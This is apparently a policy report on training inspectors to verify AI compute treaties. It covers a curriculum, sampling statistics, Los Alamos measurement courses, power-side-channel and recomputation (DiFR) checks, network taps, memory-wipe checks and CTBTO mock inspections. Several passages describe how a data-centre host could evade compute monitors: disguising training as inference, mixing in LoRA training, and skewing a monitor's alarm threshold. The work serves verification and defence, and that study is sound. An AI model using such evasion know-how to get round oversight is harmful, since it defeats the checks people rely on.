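| 8 | Seals, cameras and chain of custody | Seal a rack, then examine one that another group has tried to open | IAEA and OPCW methods, new exercise |
| 9 | Observation and interviewing | Question role-players whose stories conflict | IAEA and OPCW, but taught earlier |
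| 10 | Report writing | Write a report and defend it against another group | IAEA reporting, new exercise |
| 11–12 | Full inspection and final tests | Inspect a site from arrival to report | IAEA reactor exercise |

The OPCW's latest courses last twelve weeks. AI recruits would not need training in radiation or nerve agents, and many would already know servers well, so the school has little reason to start with a course of five or six months like the IAEA's. Based on the earlier salary estimates, twelve weeks would cost about $18,000 to $30,000 in pay per trainee, compared with $40,000 to $65,000 for six months. If the first class does badly in the closing exercise, the school should lengthen the course.

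**Law and the data centre (weeks 1 and 2).** The IAEA's slides begin with legal authority, and an AI course has an even stronger reason to do so because a data hall is full of information that the treaty does not cover. Trainees who know the limits of their powers from the start can ask in every later lesson whether they may look at a particular log or screen. The first week should also cover Tuwaitha.

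The fuel cycle gives nuclear inspectors a picture of where material should be and where someone could divert it. AI inspectors need a similar picture of a data centre, and Guo and Tomlinson provide one by dividing it into four zones. The computing zone holds the accelerators, and the storage zone holds training data and models. The access zone receives users' requests and exchanges data with the outside world. Administrators configure and monitor the system from the management zone. In class, trainees could work out what evidence a forbidden training run would leave in each zone.

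The draft also explains how the hardware fits together. A fast link such as Nvidia's NVLink can join accelerators within a rack, and a network such as InfiniBand joins the racks. An inspector who understands this can follow the cables to tell whether ten racks could work together on one large model. The draft does not cover power and cooling, so the school would need an engineer from a working site to teach those. Guo and Tomlinson were still taking public comments in September 2026, and the final version may divide the material differently.

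**Chips and workloads (weeks 3 and 5).** Trainees will find other chips besides Nvidia's. Guo and Tomlinson list Google's tensor processing units, Amazon's Trainium and several other designs, some of which their owners rarely sell. AI chips increasingly use shorter numbers, such as 8 bits instead of 16, to calculate faster. A chip's value in H100-equivalents can therefore depend on the number format, so trainees should learn to record the format next to the result.

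The week on workloads has no nuclear equivalent. When a model is being trained, accelerators repeatedly exchange updates across the network, read data in large batches and save copies of the unfinished model. During inference, many users' requests arrive at once and cause many small reads. Trainees could run both on a few servers and learn to recognise the difference in network, storage and power readings. They should then see cases that don't fit the pattern. Some training methods have the model generate huge amounts of text, which looks much like inference, and a host trying to hide a training run could add misleading traffic. An unusual pattern is a good reason to ask for more records, but it is too weak to support an accusation.

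**Records (weeks 6 and 7).** Auditing gets two weeks because inspectors will probably spend much of their time on it. Guo and Tomlinson point out that traditional audits rely on snapshots, whereas AI systems change constantly. Inspectors should therefore ask for records covering a period and compare sources that would be hard to falsify together. Suppose the job log shows 1,024 H100s standing idle for a week. Each can draw about 700 watts, so they would use about 120 megawatt-hours that week at full load, and far less when idle. If the electricity records show close to that amount beyond the site's other needs, the log is probably wrong or incomplete.

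Trainees also have to learn how often honest records disagree. The OPCW carried out 200 inspections of chemical industry sites in 2024 and recommended further information for the declarations after 108 of them. Another 11 raised issues that needed further attention, but the organisation recorded no "uncertainties". Of 807 international chemical transfers above the reporting threshold, 567, or 70%, showed discrepancies. An inspector who treated every discrepancy as cheating would accuse many honest parties, so the practice records should contain many more clerical errors than deceptions.

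**Evidence (week 8).** In 2006 the IAEA examined about 20,000 seals a year at headquarters for signs of tampering. It also used fibre-optic seals, each with a unique pattern that inspectors photographed and compared with an earlier picture. People need to handle seals to learn these checks. ABACC (2025), the joint Brazilian and Argentine nuclear inspectorate, still uses laboratory exercises to teach seals and cameras.

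Most evidence from a data centre would be digital, and AI inspectors could handle it much as an OPCW team handled evidence from a visit to Ukraine in 2024. The team received a grenade shell, two soil samples and some digital files. It verified the date, time, equipment and location data in the files and checked that the chain of custody, the record of who had held the evidence and when, was unbroken. Two laboratories then analysed the samples separately, and both found CS, a type of tear gas (OPCW). With a log file, AI inspectors would calculate its cryptographic fingerprint while the host watched and have two groups analyse separate copies. If the host later claimed that inspectors had altered the file, recalculating the fingerprint would show whether it had changed.

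**Interviews and reports (weeks 9 and 10).** Both organisations have taught some of these skills after the first course. The IAEA taught observation in its advanced programme, and the OPCW lists a course in investigative interviewing, with theory and role-play, under specialised training. AI inspectors should learn both before their first visit. Nuclear inspectors can measure fuel if they doubt a manager's account, but early AI inspectors will have few reliable instruments and will depend more on what people say.

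Trainees should start writing short reports in week 3 and learn to defend a full one in week 10. Another group would play the host's lawyers and look for any conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. The final inspection draws on the whole course and includes a written test on the law, an oral test on the findings and a practical test for each certificate. The course leaves out network taps and recomputation because they belong in later training for specialists.

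### A lesson in sampling

Statistics should come early. According to CBRNE Central's module list, a Texas A&M safeguards course teaches introductory statistics before accountancy and applied statistics at the end. In the AI course, trainees could do the first calculation in week 4 and use it again in the final inspection.

Suppose a site declares 5,000 servers, and 50 of the entries are false. The inspectors want at least a 95% chance of finding one or more of the 50. They need to check approximately

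n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

servers, where N is the number declared, d is the number falsified and β is the chance they will accept of missing all of them. With N = 5,000, d = 50 and β = 0.05, the answer is 291.

Trainees should be able to derive the formula, because otherwise they won't notice when it stops applying. A random sample of n of the N servers misses any particular false entry with probability 1 − n/N, so it misses all d false entries with probability about (1 − n/N)^d. For that probability to be 0.05 with 50 false entries, the chance of missing each one must be about 94.18%, since 0.9418^50 is about 0.05. The sample must therefore include 5.82% of the servers, which is 291.

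The formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary, because if one false entry is outside the sample, the next is a little more likely to be inside it. An exact calculation gives 290. The simpler method used earlier for the site with 1,024 accelerators would give 299 here, because it allows inspectors to pick the same server twice.

The result is easier for trainees to believe after they try it themselves. If ten trainees each draw two samples of 291 from a list with 50 false entries, on average one of the 20 samples will contain no false entries, so at least one trainee will probably miss the cheating despite doing everything right.

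The inspectors don't know how many entries are false, so they have to decide how many they need to be able to detect. That choice matters a great deal:

| False entries among 5,000 | Checks needed if inspectors recognise every false entry | Checks needed if they recognise nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 34 |
| 50 | 291 | 324 |
| 5 | 2,254 | 2,504 |
| 1 | 4,750 | Impossible with one check per server |

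The treaty should determine how many missing servers inspectors must be able to detect, much as the 8-kilogram figure sets the amount for plutonium. Three missing servers with eight H100s each would be enough to break the 16-chip limit in the draft superintelligence treaty. To have a 95% chance of noticing that three of a site's 5,000 servers were missing, inspectors would have to check 3,158. Random checks alone can't enforce such a strict limit at a large site, so the inspectorate would also need seals, cameras or devices that report automatically.

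The right-hand column uses the nine-in-ten pass mark from the earlier training objective. If inspectors recognise a share p of the false entries they check, each false entry escapes detection with probability 1 − pn/N, so they must divide the original sample size by p.

A larger sample helps only if the mistakes are independent, as when a tired inspector misreads the occasional label. If the host has put the same excellent forged label on all 50 servers, an inspector fooled by the first will be fooled by all of them, even after checking the whole site. If the inspector has a 50% chance of knowing how to spot that forgery, no sample can raise the chance of detection above 50%. A different method might raise it, such as requiring the chip to authenticate itself or having a second inspector with different training open some of the servers.

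The formula also assumes that every server has the same chance of selection. It fails if the host learns early which servers will be checked and prepares them, or if inspectors skip a locked room that contains all the false entries. A host could also move real servers from racks that inspectors have checked to racks they haven't. The team should therefore draw the sample on the day of the inspection, stop all movement of hardware until it has finished, and mark or seal what it has checked.

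Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so repairs will often leave an honest operator's list slightly out of date. If repairs have made 50 entries wrong, a sample of 291 will contain about three of them, the same number as if the host had falsified 50. Inspectors can't distinguish these cases with the formula, so they have to follow up each difference through repair orders and delivery notes. The exercise in week 4 should include both kinds of error.

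Lastly, trainees should practise putting the result into words. If the team checks 291 servers and finds no problems, it can report that it would have had about a 95% chance of finding a false entry if at least 50 had been false, provided inspectors recognise every false entry they check. It would be wrong to report that the declaration is 95% certain to be true.

The earlier training objective sets a pace of 66 checks a day, which is untested. At that pace, one inspector would need four and a half days to check the whole sample, and a team of five could finish in one day.

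### Supervising the first class

The IAEA can send new inspectors out with experienced ones, but the first AI inspectors would have no experienced colleagues. The best substitute is probably a former nuclear or chemical inspector working alongside a data-centre engineer. The former inspector can judge whether a trainee asked for what the treaty allows and kept the evidence secure, and the engineer can judge whether the trainee identified the hardware correctly. The first visits should be to cooperative sites, where a mistake is less likely to cause a diplomatic dispute.

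New inspectors should also stay on probation well beyond the course. The OPCW's probation lasts six months, so a 12-week course leaves about 14 weeks to see how someone works. An AI inspectorate could set probation at a year, the same length as the IAEA's mentoring.

Supervisors can find misread serial numbers and careless notes by repeating some of a trainee's checks. They can't easily measure how many false entries the trainee would recognise, because nobody knows how many a real site contains. The school can measure this only by planting false entries itself, so inspectors should keep taking such tests after they start work.

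## Measurement training on real material and real AI hardware

A school can grade an inspector's measurement only if it already knows the right answer. New IAEA inspectors take such tests at Los Alamos, measuring plutonium and uranium whose composition the instructors know. A school for AI inspectors could do the same with accelerators running known jobs, but the methods for measuring them are much newer than the nuclear ones, and some don't work yet.

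### Fifty years of courses at Los Alamos

Inspectors traditionally checked nuclear material by sending samples to a laboratory. Nondestructive assay is quicker, because it measures the material's radiation or heat without opening or altering the item. Summerscales traces the Los Alamos work on it to Bob Keepin, a physicist who returned in 1966 from two years at the IAEA and started a safeguards research programme. By 1971 the programme had produced a briefcase-sized, battery-powered gamma-ray detector, which the IAEA adopted.

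Inspectors then had to learn to use such instruments. Los Alamos offered its first course in 1973, and since 1980 every new IAEA inspector has had to take a two-week course there within a year of starting work. Over its first 50 years the programme ran more than 400 courses for 7,000 people from over 50 countries, including more than 1,000 IAEA inspectors.

Trainees practise on the equipment they will use in the field, and their teachers either developed it or are experts in it. The laboratory's teaching aids include a neutron detector cut open to show how it works, and cans filled with sand, polyethylene and other materials. Trainees put a radioactive source in the middle of a can and measure how the surrounding material changes the reading.

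Few other places could offer this training, because Los Alamos already held plutonium and uranium in many forms and needed instruments to track its own stock. Teaching also benefits the laboratory, since instructors hear from inspectors about problems in the field and some participants later join the staff. According to *Analysis of Historical Delta Values for IAEA/LANL NDA Training Courses* (Bonner, Geist and colleagues, 2009), the US State Department pays for the IAEA courses through a programme of technical support for safeguards.

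The IAEA therefore depends on one government for a compulsory part of its training. A budget cut or a visa dispute could leave it with inspectors who have never measured plutonium. The risk has been tolerable so far because Los Alamos has offered its original course almost every year since 1973.

Relying on one country's laboratory to train inspectors would be a bigger risk for AI than for nuclear inspection. The United States is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so the IAEA does most of its inspecting elsewhere, whereas an AI inspectorate would spend much of its time in American data centres. If only an American laboratory taught inspectors how to measure them, China could reasonably ask what the course had left out. It would be better to have a second laboratory, in another country, run the same reference jobs and compare its results with the first laboratory's.

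### What the trainees' measurements showed

The Los Alamos course ends with an exercise in which inspectors receive a list of declared items, measure them and decide which declarations to accept. To decide, they need to know how large measurement errors normally are. For this, the IAEA uses the historical delta, the typical difference between measured and declared values in past measurements of the same kind.

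Instructors used to supply an approximate delta not calculated from data. Bonner and colleagues replaced it with figures from five years of trainees' results, using two to seven courses for most methods.

Among other methods, the trainees used gamma rays to measure the enrichment of uranium and neutrons to measure the mass of plutonium. Enrichment is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. This isotope emits gamma rays with an energy of 185.7 kiloelectronvolts, and if the sample is thick enough, their intensity is proportional to its enrichment. Some plutonium isotopes split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, so inspectors count the neutrons that arrive together.

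| Measurement | Historical delta | Three deltas |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment, sodium iodide detector | 3.47% | 10.4% |
| Uranium enrichment, cadmium zinc telluride detector | 6.16% | 18.5% |
| Plutonium isotopes, germanium detector | 3.21% | 9.6% |
| Mass of pure plutonium, neutron counter | 4.31% | 12.9% |
| Mass of impure plutonium, neutron counter | 10.71% | 32.1% |
| Uranium mass, active neutron counter | 12.02% | 36.1% |
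| Uranium, neutron collar | 3.21% | 9.6% |

The sodium iodide detectors did better than the cadmium zinc telluride ones mainly because they detect more gamma rays. But they are poor at separating gamma rays of similar energy, so another radioactive material nearby can bias the result without the inspector noticing. Impurities in plutonium produce extra neutrons, so the delta for impure items is more than twice as large as for pure ones. A single limit for all plutonium would be too strict for some items and too loose for others.

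These figures are for beginners in a classroom. The trainees calibrated their detectors over a very wide range, typically 60% to 90% enrichment, whereas a field calibration might cover 3% to 4%. Bonner and colleagues expected experienced users to do better with at least some of the methods. The figures are suitable for grading the exercise but not for use in field procedures.

### The three-delta rule

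An inspector normally accepts a declaration if

|measured − declared| ÷ declared ≤ 3 × historical delta

Suppose a facility declares that an item is enriched to 4.00%, and the inspector uses a sodium iodide detector. The detector's delta of 3.47% gives a limit of about 10.4%, so any reading between about 3.58% and 4.42% passes. A reading of 3.70% passes because it is 7.5% below the declared value, but 3.50% fails because it is 12.5% below.

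If the limit is too wide, inspectors will accept more false declarations. Suppose the true enrichment is 3.40%, which is 15% below the declaration, and the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.47% of the declared value. With the 10.4% limit, the inspector would wrongly accept the item about 9% of the time. Using the other detector's delta of 6.16% would widen the limit to 18.5%, and the inspector would then wrongly accept the item about 84% of the time with the same instrument.

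Bonner and colleagues consider a delta that is too large worse than one that is too small. Inspectors can run more tests when an honest item fails, but they have no reason to retest a false item that has passed.

Planners also need to define the delta precisely. Bonner and colleagues describe it as a standard deviation in one place and as the average size of the error in another. If errors follow a bell curve, the three-delta rule rejects about 0.3% of honest items under the first definition and 1.7% under the second, a difference that an inspectorate measuring thousands of items would notice.

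Even with a correct limit, a state could take 5% from each of 100 items, and each would still pass the sodium iodide limit about 94% of the time. Inspectors can catch this by averaging the differences, because random errors mostly cancel out. Over 100 items, the remaining uncertainty would be about 0.35%, so a 5% shortfall would be obvious. Averaging doesn't help with an error that all the measurements share, such as a bad calibration.

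### Recognising training from a chip's power supply

AI inspectors would need the same kind of error rates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reported that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting AI training from power use. Experiments later that year produced the first useful figures.

Each training step ends with an update to the model's weights, which inference doesn't involve. The update moves a lot of data through memory but requires relatively little arithmetic, so the chip's power use dips in a recognisable way.

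In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified workloads on one H200 from changes in its supply current. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around the cables of its auxiliary power supply and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen. It did almost as well with only one in every 256 samples from each recording, so a school may not need the fastest recording equipment.

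The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. The software detected three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise. The fourth mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that updates only a small set of added weights. The software detected this one 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time after the researchers added a rule specifically for detecting the dip. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so an operator who used them would need more chips or more time.

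This approach requires examples of forbidden work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only permitted work on an H200 and had software flag anything that looked different. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training hidden in five ways. In a day-long test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

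Those are excellent results, but the chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours. The monitor covered less than half an hour of inference, and although it raised no alarms, that is too short a time to rule out a true alarm rate as high as 6.3 an hour. Kimpson used one small model, and his disguises did not include the LoRA mixture that had caused the most trouble before.

The most useful part of the experiment for a school is how the monitor failed. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of a set of permitted recordings lay above it. When he added 18 windows of training to the 340 permitted windows in that set, training made up just over 5% of the total, and the threshold rose to the level of the training scores. The monitor then missed every window of the best-hidden training run and raised no more alarms on permitted work than before. Setting the threshold too high is the same mistake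 as using a historical delta that is too large, but here a dishonest host could cause it deliberately.

Kimpson recommends "positive controls", or running known training to check whether the monitor detects it. The control has to resemble the cheating inspectors worry about. After he corrupted the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so a control using undisguised training would have given inspectors false confidence.

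Someone also has to watch the host record its permitted work, and the recording should cover several days. When Kimpson took a short reference from a single inference run, the software flagged 29% of honest inference recorded on other days. Trainees should learn that an alarm means only that the work differs from the declaration. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm almost constantly during undeclared but ordinary non-AI computing.

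### How much computing can a power meter reveal?

Recognising a type of work is easier than measuring its amount. The energy a chip uses for one operation depends on the number format, the values it multiplies and where the data sits in memory. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that energy per operation varied roughly 25-fold on an Nvidia A100, an older accelerator. A host could therefore run its declared work using less energy per operation and use the saved energy for other work.

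They calculated the most hidden work that a power meter could miss, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. It is the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b

capacity limit = g × (1 − h)

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The energy per operation is between r_low and r_high for the declared work and r_hidden for the hidden work. The term b allows for uncertainty about the machine's idle power, and g is how much faster the hidden work can run in its own number format.

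On the A100, declared work in a 16-bit format used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, while hidden work in an 8-bit format used as little as 0.51 and could run twice as fast. The value of b was about 0.26. If the declared work uses 42% of the machine's normal capacity, both limits come to about 1.16, so the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to about 116% of that capacity.

That figure assumes the best case for the host on every term at once, so a real cheat might not reach it. But the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. If inspectors can rerun the declared work and observe how the chip is operating, they can estimate much more accurately how much energy it should have used. With the tightest set of restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9%. Inspectors should therefore learn power metering and recomputation together.

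A meter on the whole building would be less intrusive than a coil on every chip. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use has a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, using a meter that took only two readings a second.

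Varying the amount of work in each step hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs, and in small tests they needed 93% to 267% more computing to train equally well. However, the power data were simulated. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector, and nobody yet knows how often that would happen in a real building.

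### Copying the traffic with network taps

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design in which taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. The inspectors keep the fingerprints and can later pick one and ask the host for the original data, which must produce the same fingerprint. Inspectors therefore don't need to take away all the host's data.

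The fingerprint comparison is exact, so mistakes come from elsewhere. The installer might overlook a cable, the tap might drop data when traffic is heavy, or a host could hide a message in the timing of ordinary traffic. A school can measure how much data the tap drops by sending a known amount through it and counting what arrives, and it should do this at full load.

An inspector can't determine from the fingerprints alone whether the work was allowed. An April version of the paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), presents the method as a source of raw evidence for later checks and excludes undeclared computers from its scope. Trainees should practise explaining these limits to a colleague who thinks a matching fingerprint proves compliance.

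Taps are most practical at the edge of a data centre. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps there would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, because relatively little data crosses that boundary. Traffic between accelerators inside the building is far heavier, and he expects tapping it would have to begin gradually.

A simpler exercise is to check a limit on bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of chips, perhaps 128, communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the world. The chips could then answer users' questions but not take part efficiently in a larger training run. If a model has ten billion weights and the update to each weight takes two bytes, one full exchange of updates is 20 gigabytes, whereas a long written answer is a few kilobytes. Trainees could send both through the restricted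 link and time them.

### Recomputation and the Amodo pilot

The main difficulty with recomputation is that computers often produce different results from the same computation, even when nobody is cheating. They round numbers after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a tiny numerical difference can change which token comes next. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, with deliberate randomness turned off.

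DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", measures the disagreement instead of demanding an exact match. Models usually choose each token by giving every candidate a score and adding random noise. The host and the inspector agree on a seed, a number that determines the noise, so both add the same noise. The inspector then runs the host's text through a trusted copy of the model and calculates, for each token,

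gap = score of the inspector's top choice − score of the host's choice

If the inspector and the host chose the same token, the gap is zero. If the inspector's top choice scores 12.40 and the host's choice scores 12.38, rounding is a plausible explanation for the gap of 0.02. A gap of 3 would be much more suspicious, although inspectors average the gaps over many tokens before they judge.

In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. One way to cheat is to round the model's weights to 4 bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but changes it slightly. DiFR distinguished this from honest runs almost perfectly after 300 tokens, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Subtler changes took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A variant that also compares the model's internal calculations detected the 4-bit weights after two tokens, but it requires the host to record extra data while the model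 runs.

Inspectors must set the threshold from honest runs on hardware they trust, and they face the same choice as with impure plutonium. When Karvonen and colleagues combined honest results from A100s and H200s for one model, normal disagreement ranged so widely that the basic method could no longer detect the smallest changes. It could detect them again when the inspector's hardware and software matched the host's. An inspectorate should therefore keep a separate baseline for each common combination of chip and software, or trainees will learn to accept work they should question.

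DiFR checks inference. Training takes much longer to repeat, and small differences can build up from one step to the next, so success with DiFR doesn't mean that inspectors can recompute a training run.

Amodo is trying to turn these methods into a working system. Its pilot combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* explains how such parts could fit together. The taps record fingerprints of the traffic, and powerful computers with no outside connection repeat a random sample of the work. Small, simple devices calculate the fingerprints and control what information leaves, because inspectors can examine them for back doors much more thoroughly than they could a whole server.

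Amodo described the pilot in 2026 while still building it, and reported no results. The developers of *Fides*, an open-source testbed for part of the same approach, summarise an Amodo status report that divided the engineering into 17 workstreams, most of which had not started or were not on track. Trainees could learn a great deal by helping to build and test the system, but a school can't yet present it as a standard procedure.

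### Checking that memory is empty

Inspectors might want a host to clear a server's memory before a new job begins, so that no forbidden model remains. One approach is to fill the memory with random data, then send a query that the server can answer quickly only if it has kept all the data. Random data can't be compressed, so no room should be left for anything else.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested methods of proving erasure on small internet-connected devices. The methods were feasible, although slow devices needed several seconds, and none was best in every situation. Proving erasure is much harder for a rack of accelerators because it has many kinds of memory and storage, and any part the inspectors miss could hold a model or help the server cheat.

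Even a small omission in a wipe matters, because 1% of the roughly 1,100 gigabytes of memory in eight H200s is enough for a model with more than five billion weights. Amodo's first attempt to wipe a whole rack reportedly took about 24 hours and may have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. One possible remedy is to keep storage drives out of the racks that inspectors need to wipe.

Nvidia's accelerators can also overwrite their own memory, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes. This helps protect one customer's data from the next customer, but inspectors who relied on it would be trusting software and hardware that the host might have altered.

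### A two-week laboratory course

After the twelve-week course for new inspectors, specialists could take a two-week laboratory course, the same length as the one at Los Alamos. They would need at least two servers with different accelerators, such as A100s and H200s, to see how the baseline changes with the accelerator. They would also need a current probe and recorder, a power meter for the rack, a network switch with taps, and a separate machine for recomputation.

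A school could start before it had bought all of this. Gargiulo and Kulp have published 1,610 recordings, including 680 of disguised training, and Kimpson has published his 23.4 hours of measurements. The DiFR software is also free to use. Trainees could spend the first two days working with these and the rest of the course making their own measurements.

The school would use reference workloads, which are fully documented computing jobs, in place of plutonium of known composition. Each would consist of fixed code, model weights, input data and random seeds, along with the exact chip and software versions and a log of every training step. The school knows what each job does because it wrote it, but the power readings may still change from day to day or after a software update. Instructors should therefore record each workload on several days and repeat the recordings whenever the equipment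 changes.

| Reference workload | Method | Right conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Declared text generation with an open model | Power and recomputation | Accept |
| Declared work that is missing from the reference recording | Power | The reference is incomplete |
| Training that uses spare capacity during inference | Power | Reject the declaration |
| An undeclared scientific simulation | Power | Undeclared, but no evidence of training |
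| The declared model with weights rounded to 4 bits | Recomputation | Reject the declaration |
| The declared model on another permitted chip | Recomputation | Accept, using that chip's baseline |
| Declared traffic plus a second cable without a tap | Network tap | The evidence is incomplete |
| A cleared server with one storage drive left untouched | Memory check | The server is not fully cleared |

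Los Alamos lets trainees change the conditions of a measurement to find out where it stops working, and an AI course should do the same. Trainees could move the probe, change the number of users the model is serving, or mix two jobs on one chip. Instructors should also secretly include an AI training workload in one group's reference recording. The group's monitor would then probably raise no alarm, and the group would remember why it reached the wrong answer.

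If a method raises no false alarms in n independent trials where no one is cheating, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 such trials. Twenty trainees could do this in one course if each made 15 measurements. Cutting one long recording into 300 pieces would not be equivalent, because a fault in the recording would affect all of them.

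The same rule explains why Kimpson's half-hour without an alarm was compatible with 6.3 alarms an hour. A school would need about 72 hours of inference without an alarm to show that a monitor raises less than one false alarm a day. The false-alarm rate matters because inspectors would be watching many chips. At one alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a site with 1,024 accelerators would produce about 116 alarms an hour, far more than a team could investigate.

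After each class, the school should calculate how often trainees missed cheating and how often they raised false alarms, separately for each method, chip and software version. Instructors should repeat perhaps a fifth of the measurements. If an instructor gets the same wrong answer as the trainee, the method is probably at fault, but if the instructor gets the right answer, the trainee needs more practice. Over several years, these records would become the AI counterpart of the historical deltas.

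For the final exercise, trainees could receive 20 declarations, measure the jobs they describe, and mark each declaration as accepted, rejected or undecided. The "undecided" option is important because the methods are so immature that an inspector will often be right to ask for more evidence. A trainee who chooses it every time should still fail.

Amodo could offer practice soonest because it already hosts the H200 that both Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson used. Fellows in a project at MATS, a research fellowship, study a data-centre accelerator surrounded by sensors, a setup close to the bench a school would need. Lucid Computing's test site would suit the later, more adversarial exercises. Instructors could come from the more than 100 researchers and engineers who met in May at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) to discuss recomputation, sensors and other ways to produce trustworthy evidence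 about AI systems.

A university or Britain's AI Security Institute would be a more independent permanent host, and Amodo and others could lend equipment and teachers. If a second laboratory in China got different error rates from the same workloads, the two laboratories would have found a technical problem before it led to an accusation.

### Methods that are not ready to be standard procedure

Measuring a chip's power use, tapping the network at the edge of a small cluster and checking inference with DiFR are mature enough for supervised practice. Trainees can take the measurements, compare them with a known answer and learn how each method fails. But the power results come from single accelerators, and taps and recomputation still face the open problems that Baker and colleagues listed in 2025, so for now a positive result is only a reason to ask for more evidence.

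Four other methods should be taught in a research seminar for now: estimating the total amount of hidden computing from power alone, detecting training from a building's power supply, recomputing large training runs, and proving that a whole rack is empty. Trainees should know what these methods might make possible, because a treaty may rely on them later, but the school should not certify trainees in them. For the methods it does certify, the certificate should name the chips and software on which the inspector passed the test, because recognising hidden training on an H200 doesn't show that an inspector can do so on one of Google's chips.

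## Exercises at mock facilities

In an inspection exercise, participants rehearse a whole visit, some playing the inspectors and others the host. A course can teach inspectors to count servers, check seals and measure power use, but it usually teaches one skill at a time, with an instructor who wants them to succeed. In an exercise, inspectors also have to divide the work among themselves, bargain over access, finish before a deadline and decide what to report when the evidence is incomplete. The IAEA trains nuclear inspectors this way in an exercise at a working reactor. A school for AI inspectors would probably have to start with a mock facility, a site arranged to imitate a data centre under inspection, because the owners of real data centres have customers to protect.

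### Searching for a nuclear explosion in Jordan

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has run the largest inspection exercises, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. It can't carry out real inspections until the treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, enters into force. Several countries whose ratification the treaty requires have not ratified it.

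In *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*, Mackby (2015) describes the Jordan exercise, which she attended as a technical observer. Forty inspectors searched 1,000 square kilometres beside the Dead Sea, the largest area the treaty allows, for signs that the fictional state of Maridia had set off a bomb underground. About 200 experts from 44 countries took part. The exercise lasted five weeks and cost about $20 million. The organisation paid half, and the European Union and ten countries contributed the rest, partly in kind. Preparation took four years (CTBTO, 2014).

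Much of that time went into making the evidence convincing. A task force considered 150 possible locations. The planners set off three chemical explosions to produce seismic signals and added radioactive gases to some of the inspectors' samples before the laboratory analysed them. Only the control team, which kept the exercise within its scenario, knew the answer in advance.

The inspectors worked 12 to 14 hours a day because they had a huge area to search in a shortened inspection period. They also had to hurry because the evidence was supposed to be disappearing. Xenon-133, one of the gases they were looking for, loses half its radioactivity every 5.24 days, so less than 2% remains after a month. Within ten days they had marked 29 areas of interest, and they soon concentrated on two: a hillside with a locked door and an old quarry.

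The experts playing Maridia acted as a reluctant government might. They said that permission for heavy drilling equipment normally took three weeks, and they declared part of the quarry off limits. They also had an innocent explanation for each finding. The seismic event was an earthquake on a known fault, the xenon came from a factory making medical isotopes, and the radioactive iodine came from a groundwater study. When a pipe cap came off in an inspector's hand, Maridia's representative threatened to bar the team from the site, because inspectors had to ask before touching anything. Trainees who know that rule can still forget it after twelve hours in the field.

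The team eventually found enough xenon and argon under the quarry to make Maridia's explanations hard to believe. John Walker, who led the evaluation, said in CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* that the exercise had succeeded "on its own terms" and improved on the one in 2008. The experts Mackby spoke to also approved of it, but said inspectors had missed some obvious signs, taken too few samples and underestimated travel times. A camera and some radiation detectors had failed, and the experts thought staff should have tested the equipment more often while it was stored in Vienna.

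The exercise had 30 days, while the treaty allows up to 130 for an inspection, and Maridia's team of about 25 was smaller than a real host's would be. The planners added gas to samples after the inspectors had collected them, so the results couldn't show whether the same sampling would have caught gas leaking from a real explosion. The accused state was guilty in the only scenario, so the exercise couldn't measure how often the same team would accuse an innocent state.

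### The 2026 exercise in Namibia

The latest exercise ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026 in Namibia's Erongo region. CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025* shows that the organisation had originally planned to hold it a year earlier in another country. According to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), about 250 experts took part, including stand-in inspectors nominated by governments and external evaluators. They again brought about 150 tonnes of equipment. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, reported that teams were searching about 900 square kilometres for planted sites.

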